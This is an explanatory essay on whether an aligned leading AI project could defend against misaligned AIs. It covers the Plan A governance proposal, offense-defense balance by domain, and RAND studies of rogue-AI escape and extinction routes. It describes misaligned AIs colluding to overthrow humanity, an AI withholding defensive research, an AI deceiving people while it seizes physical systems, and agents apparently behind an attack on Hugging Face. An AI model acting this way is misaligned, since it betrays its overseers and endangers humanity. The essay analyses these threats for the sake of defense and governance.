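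Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, questioned whether anyone would build the defenses in time. He noted that chatbots had drawn some users into delusions and that nobody had built an AI beforehand to talk them out of it. One missing product is weak evidence, but the slow installation of air filters in American schools also supports his doubt.

### If the aligned AI is ahead

In this dispute the misaligned AI leads and the aligned one follows. Putting the aligned AI in front turns the defender's six-month delay into a six-month head start, a gain of 12 months. The table shows the effect in three illustrative cases, with times in months.

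| Attack time | Defense time | Aligned side six months behind | Aligned side six months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 36 | Defense ready 6 months early | Defense ready 18 months early |
| 24 | 24 | Defense 6 months late | Defense ready 6 months early |
| 6 | 36 | Defense 36 months late | Defense 24 months late |

Davidson's argument fits the first case, where both sides need years and it hardly matters whether the attacker or the defender is ahead. It hardly matters in the third case either, which is closer to an engineered pandemic in an unprepared world. Who is ahead decides the outcome only when the attack and defense times are within six months of each other. If a six-month lag is too short to doom a defender, a six-month lead is also too short to protect an aligned leader that needs years to install its defenses.

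Other parts of Kokotajlo's argument favor an aligned leader more clearly. As the stronger AI, an aligned leader can think of strategies its opponent has missed, and it may also have the larger industrial base and the government's trust. Defensive research is also safer, because an aligned leader has no reason to hold back important technologies. Abram Demski, another commenter, pointed out that in *AI 2027* every defensive technology would come from AIs in the misaligned coalition, which could fail to produce the ones that mattered.

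But a leader can't be certain that its AI is aligned, and Davidson suggests a way to check. The company asks the AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and separately asks human experts for theirs. If the experts have an excellent idea that the AI left out, that is some evidence the AI is holding back. Kokotajlo doubts that employees would agree on what such a gap meant, especially if the company's executives already trusted the AI. He accepts that this would be different if the whole company distrusted it and insisted on the work. The test takes little enough effort that a leader should probably run it anyway, though it can't reveal ideas that neither the experts nor the AI listed.

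#### Would misaligned AIs cooperate?

Lukas Finnveden, also commenting on Kokotajlo's post, worried that several misaligned AIs would work together to overthrow humanity and divide the gains. Davidson replied that one of them could do better by informing on the others, because humans can offer rewards through courts and contracts, while an AI planning a coup gives its partners little reason to trust its promises. Finnveden supports making such offers but thinks it less than 50 percent likely that people would credibly promise AIs a large share of future resources, even if that would prevent a takeover. Davidson answered that many AIs might settle for much less.

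Cooperation among followers matters to an aligned leader because several weak followers could act as one strong one. Five followers with 5 percent of the world's computing power each would together have more than a leader with 20 percent. Offering them deals early, before they can communicate freely, looks worthwhile even if only one accepts.

### Plan A

Kokotajlo told a commenter that he thinks offense generally beats defense in AI-related matters. He still shares Buterin's worry about building a single dominant project that stops all the others, and wants countries to govern AI development together. He admits this is "one hegemon" in some sense, but only about as much as the UN Security Council is.

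A year later his group, the AI Futures Project, turned this view into a detailed proposal, *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. Under its "Plan A," which the group calls a recommendation and not a prediction, the United States and China agree to prevent a runaway acceleration of AI research, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes the plan's call for a "verified slowdown" involving companies in several countries. Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan, not a forecast* describes sabotage as one of the choices the two governments face before they settle on a deal.

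The plan deliberately gives up the leader's advantage. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 interview by 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo says other companies and countries should be able to catch up, because he doesn't want a few executives or one president to control all the most capable AIs. He expects them to catch up naturally if companies publish their research methods and nobody lets AI research accelerate out of control. The leader would accept followers only if inspectors could see them.

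#### Hidden followers

A country could still cheat on the deal. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a personal account by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, gives the project's estimate that governments could locate 98.5 percent of existing AI chips. Most are in enormous datacenters, and sales records would lead to many of the rest. A country that hid the other 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. AI Futures Project puts the chance that a covert project succeeds below 10 percent, in a passage that a reader of its blog quotes. The reader objects that a country could still gain from cheating, because the deal slows its rival even if the covert project fails.

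These are the planners' estimates of how well their own plan would work, and they depend heavily on how much computing power a dangerous AI needs. Alexander accepts that this kind of deal becomes impossible once university-grade hardware is enough to build one, since anyone could hide a few machines. In a discussion of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one reader expected researchers to discover and publish a method that needs so little computing power. Another replied that about 90 percent of progress in algorithms depends on large-scale computing, which would keep small laboratories behind. A commenter on *AI 2040* worried that published methods could make existing open-weight models dangerous. Openness makes cheating easier to detect, but it may also help followers that nobody is inspecting.

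Plan A also contains a form of preemption. If the deal breaks down, each side can destroy the datacenters that the other has built since the deal began. Each might hold kill switches for the other's datacenters, or the United States might build in Mongolia and China in Canada, where destroying a datacenter would be less likely to start a war. Both countries consent to this arrangement in advance, which avoids many of the dangers of a surprise strike. The arrangement works only if neither side can disable the switches or move its chips first.

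Economic growth could upset the deal even if nobody cheats on AI. Alexander gives the example of an American economy growing by 150 percent a year while China's grows by 100 percent. If they started equal, the American economy would be about nine times as large as China's after ten years. The plan therefore also limits growth to about one doubling a year.

The planners aren't confident that any of this will happen. The interview's published summary gives a 5 to 20 percent chance of Plan A or something like it, and Kokotajlo sees a roughly 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even if it is adopted. These figures imply a 4 to 17 percent chance that countries adopt the plan and avoid catastrophe. *AI National Security Scenarios*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, also concludes that managing the risks will probably require cooperation between rival AI powers, but it offers a less detailed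 mechanism.

### RAND's exercise and assessments

In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises of 2025, players acted as senior American national security officials. In the Robot Insurgency scenario, they had to respond to a deadly cyberattack on the United States before they knew whether a foreign government, another human group or an AI acting on its own was responsible. Their preferred response depended heavily on whom they blamed. Threatening a rival government makes sense if it ordered the attack, but if an AI has escaped, that government may be a necessary partner.

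The exercise suggests that a defense could fail because the government can't identify the attacker, even if it has plenty of military power. The real attack on Hugging Face makes this more credible, since OpenAI took a week to find that its own agents were probably behind it. A leader that wants to tolerate followers should therefore prepare to investigate AI incidents quickly and have ways to share evidence with rivals. The exercise can't show how long a real investigation would take.

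RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, analyzes whether an AI could kill every human using nuclear weapons, pathogens or deliberate changes to the climate. The researchers found that extinction would be extremely hard to bring about by any of these routes, but they could not rule it out.

Nuclear war looked the least likely to cause human extinction, because people are so numerous and spread out. A pathogen could come closer, but even one that killed 99.99 percent of humanity would leave about 800,000 people, whom the AI would have to find. An AI could also make the planet uninhabitable by manufacturing enormous quantities of gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, but this would take a large industry and a long time. In each case the AI would also need to control important physical systems, keep running without human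 maintenance, and deceive people about what it was doing.

This is more reassuring about extinction than about a leader's security, because a pandemic that killed 10 percent of humanity would still be a catastrophe, and an AI could take control without killing most people. The more useful finding is that extinction would take many steps and probably a long time, which gives defenders several chances to interrupt it.

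Vermeer's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025) examines three ways governments could respond to a rogue AI that had spread around the world. They could set off nuclear weapons high above the Earth to damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, but covering the United States alone would take dozens of explosions. They could shut down the internet, though engineers designed it to keep working when parts of it fail. They could also release specialized AI programs to hunt the rogue AI or compete with it for computers, but these programs could themselves get out of control.

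None of the three looked both effective and acceptably safe. The first two would also damage the hospitals, power companies and communications that people would need during the crisis. Preemption against an AI that has already escaped is therefore a poor fallback. A leader that intends to rely on preemption has to act while the AI is still in a few known datacenters.

### What experts expect in each domain

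There seems to be no large survey of experts on which side advanced AI favors in each domain. The closest study in biology is from 2025, when the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts and 22 experienced forecasters about human-caused epidemics. The median expert put the yearly chance of one that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3 percent. That estimate rose to 1.5 percent if AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test, but only to 0.4 percent if DNA orders also had mandatory screening and closed models had strong safeguards.

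Over ten years, these rates add up to about 3 percent, 14 percent and 4 percent. So the experts expected AI to help attackers considerably, but ordinary precautions to cancel most of that help. The second precaution is already weaker than they assumed, because Beam, an open-weight model, has a reported score more than twice the expert average on a test of the same kind. Most of the experts also thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but a model had already done so by the time the study came out.

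On software, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* leaves open whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre forecast in 2025 that by 2027 a divide would be growing between organizations that can keep up with AI-assisted attacks and a large number that can't. Dave Chismon, of the same agency, has since argued that attackers can use AI more freely for now. These judgments are compatible, because the average organization may be no worse off while the weakest become much easier to attack.

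Barten and Martin are among the few writers to rate several domains side by side. They call their ratings speculative and did not base them on a survey.

| Domain | Barten and Martin's rating of the current balance | What they think it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Strongly offense-dominant | Whether detection can keep up with the creation of pathogens |
| Software | Moderately offense-dominant | Whether formal verification works on large programs, and how fast people adopt defenses |
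| Influence on the public | Unclear, possibly offense-dominant | Whether true information can compete with propaganda |
| Influence on individuals | Unclear | Whether AI can overcome strong convictions, and whether a defensive AI can prevent it |
| Physical force | Depends on the situation | Sensors, response times and new weapons |
| Economic competition | Uncertain | How much of the economy an AI needs before people lose control |

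Experts agree most about biology. Kokotajlo considers misuse by weak actors mostly manageable, except for bioweapons. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told 80,000 Hours that AI is already crossing important biological thresholds and that investment in defensive technology has been too low. Buterin is more hopeful, but he too expects a biological war with AI to be extremely dangerous. They mostly agree that the world is unprepared, which doesn't mean they agree that preparation would fail.

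The disagreement over software is largely about timing. Buterin describes where he expects the contest to end, while Barten and Martin rate the current balance. Both could be right, in which case the dangerous period would be the years in between.

People disagree about physical force because they imagine different opponents. An AI with no factories would need a long and visible effort to build an army, but Kokotajlo imagines one that already runs the American and Chinese economies. No amount of local armor seems likely to defeat that AI, so a leader would have to keep a misaligned AI from gaining such a position.

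On persuasion, Kokotajlo and Buterin disagree mainly about who would supply the defense. Kokotajlo objected to Buterin's personal AI advisers because, in *AI 2027*, no trustworthy company is close enough to the frontier to build good ones. An aligned leader could build them, but officials in other countries might not trust an adviser from the world's most powerful AI project. They would have better reason to trust it if their own experts could inspect it and run it on their own computers.
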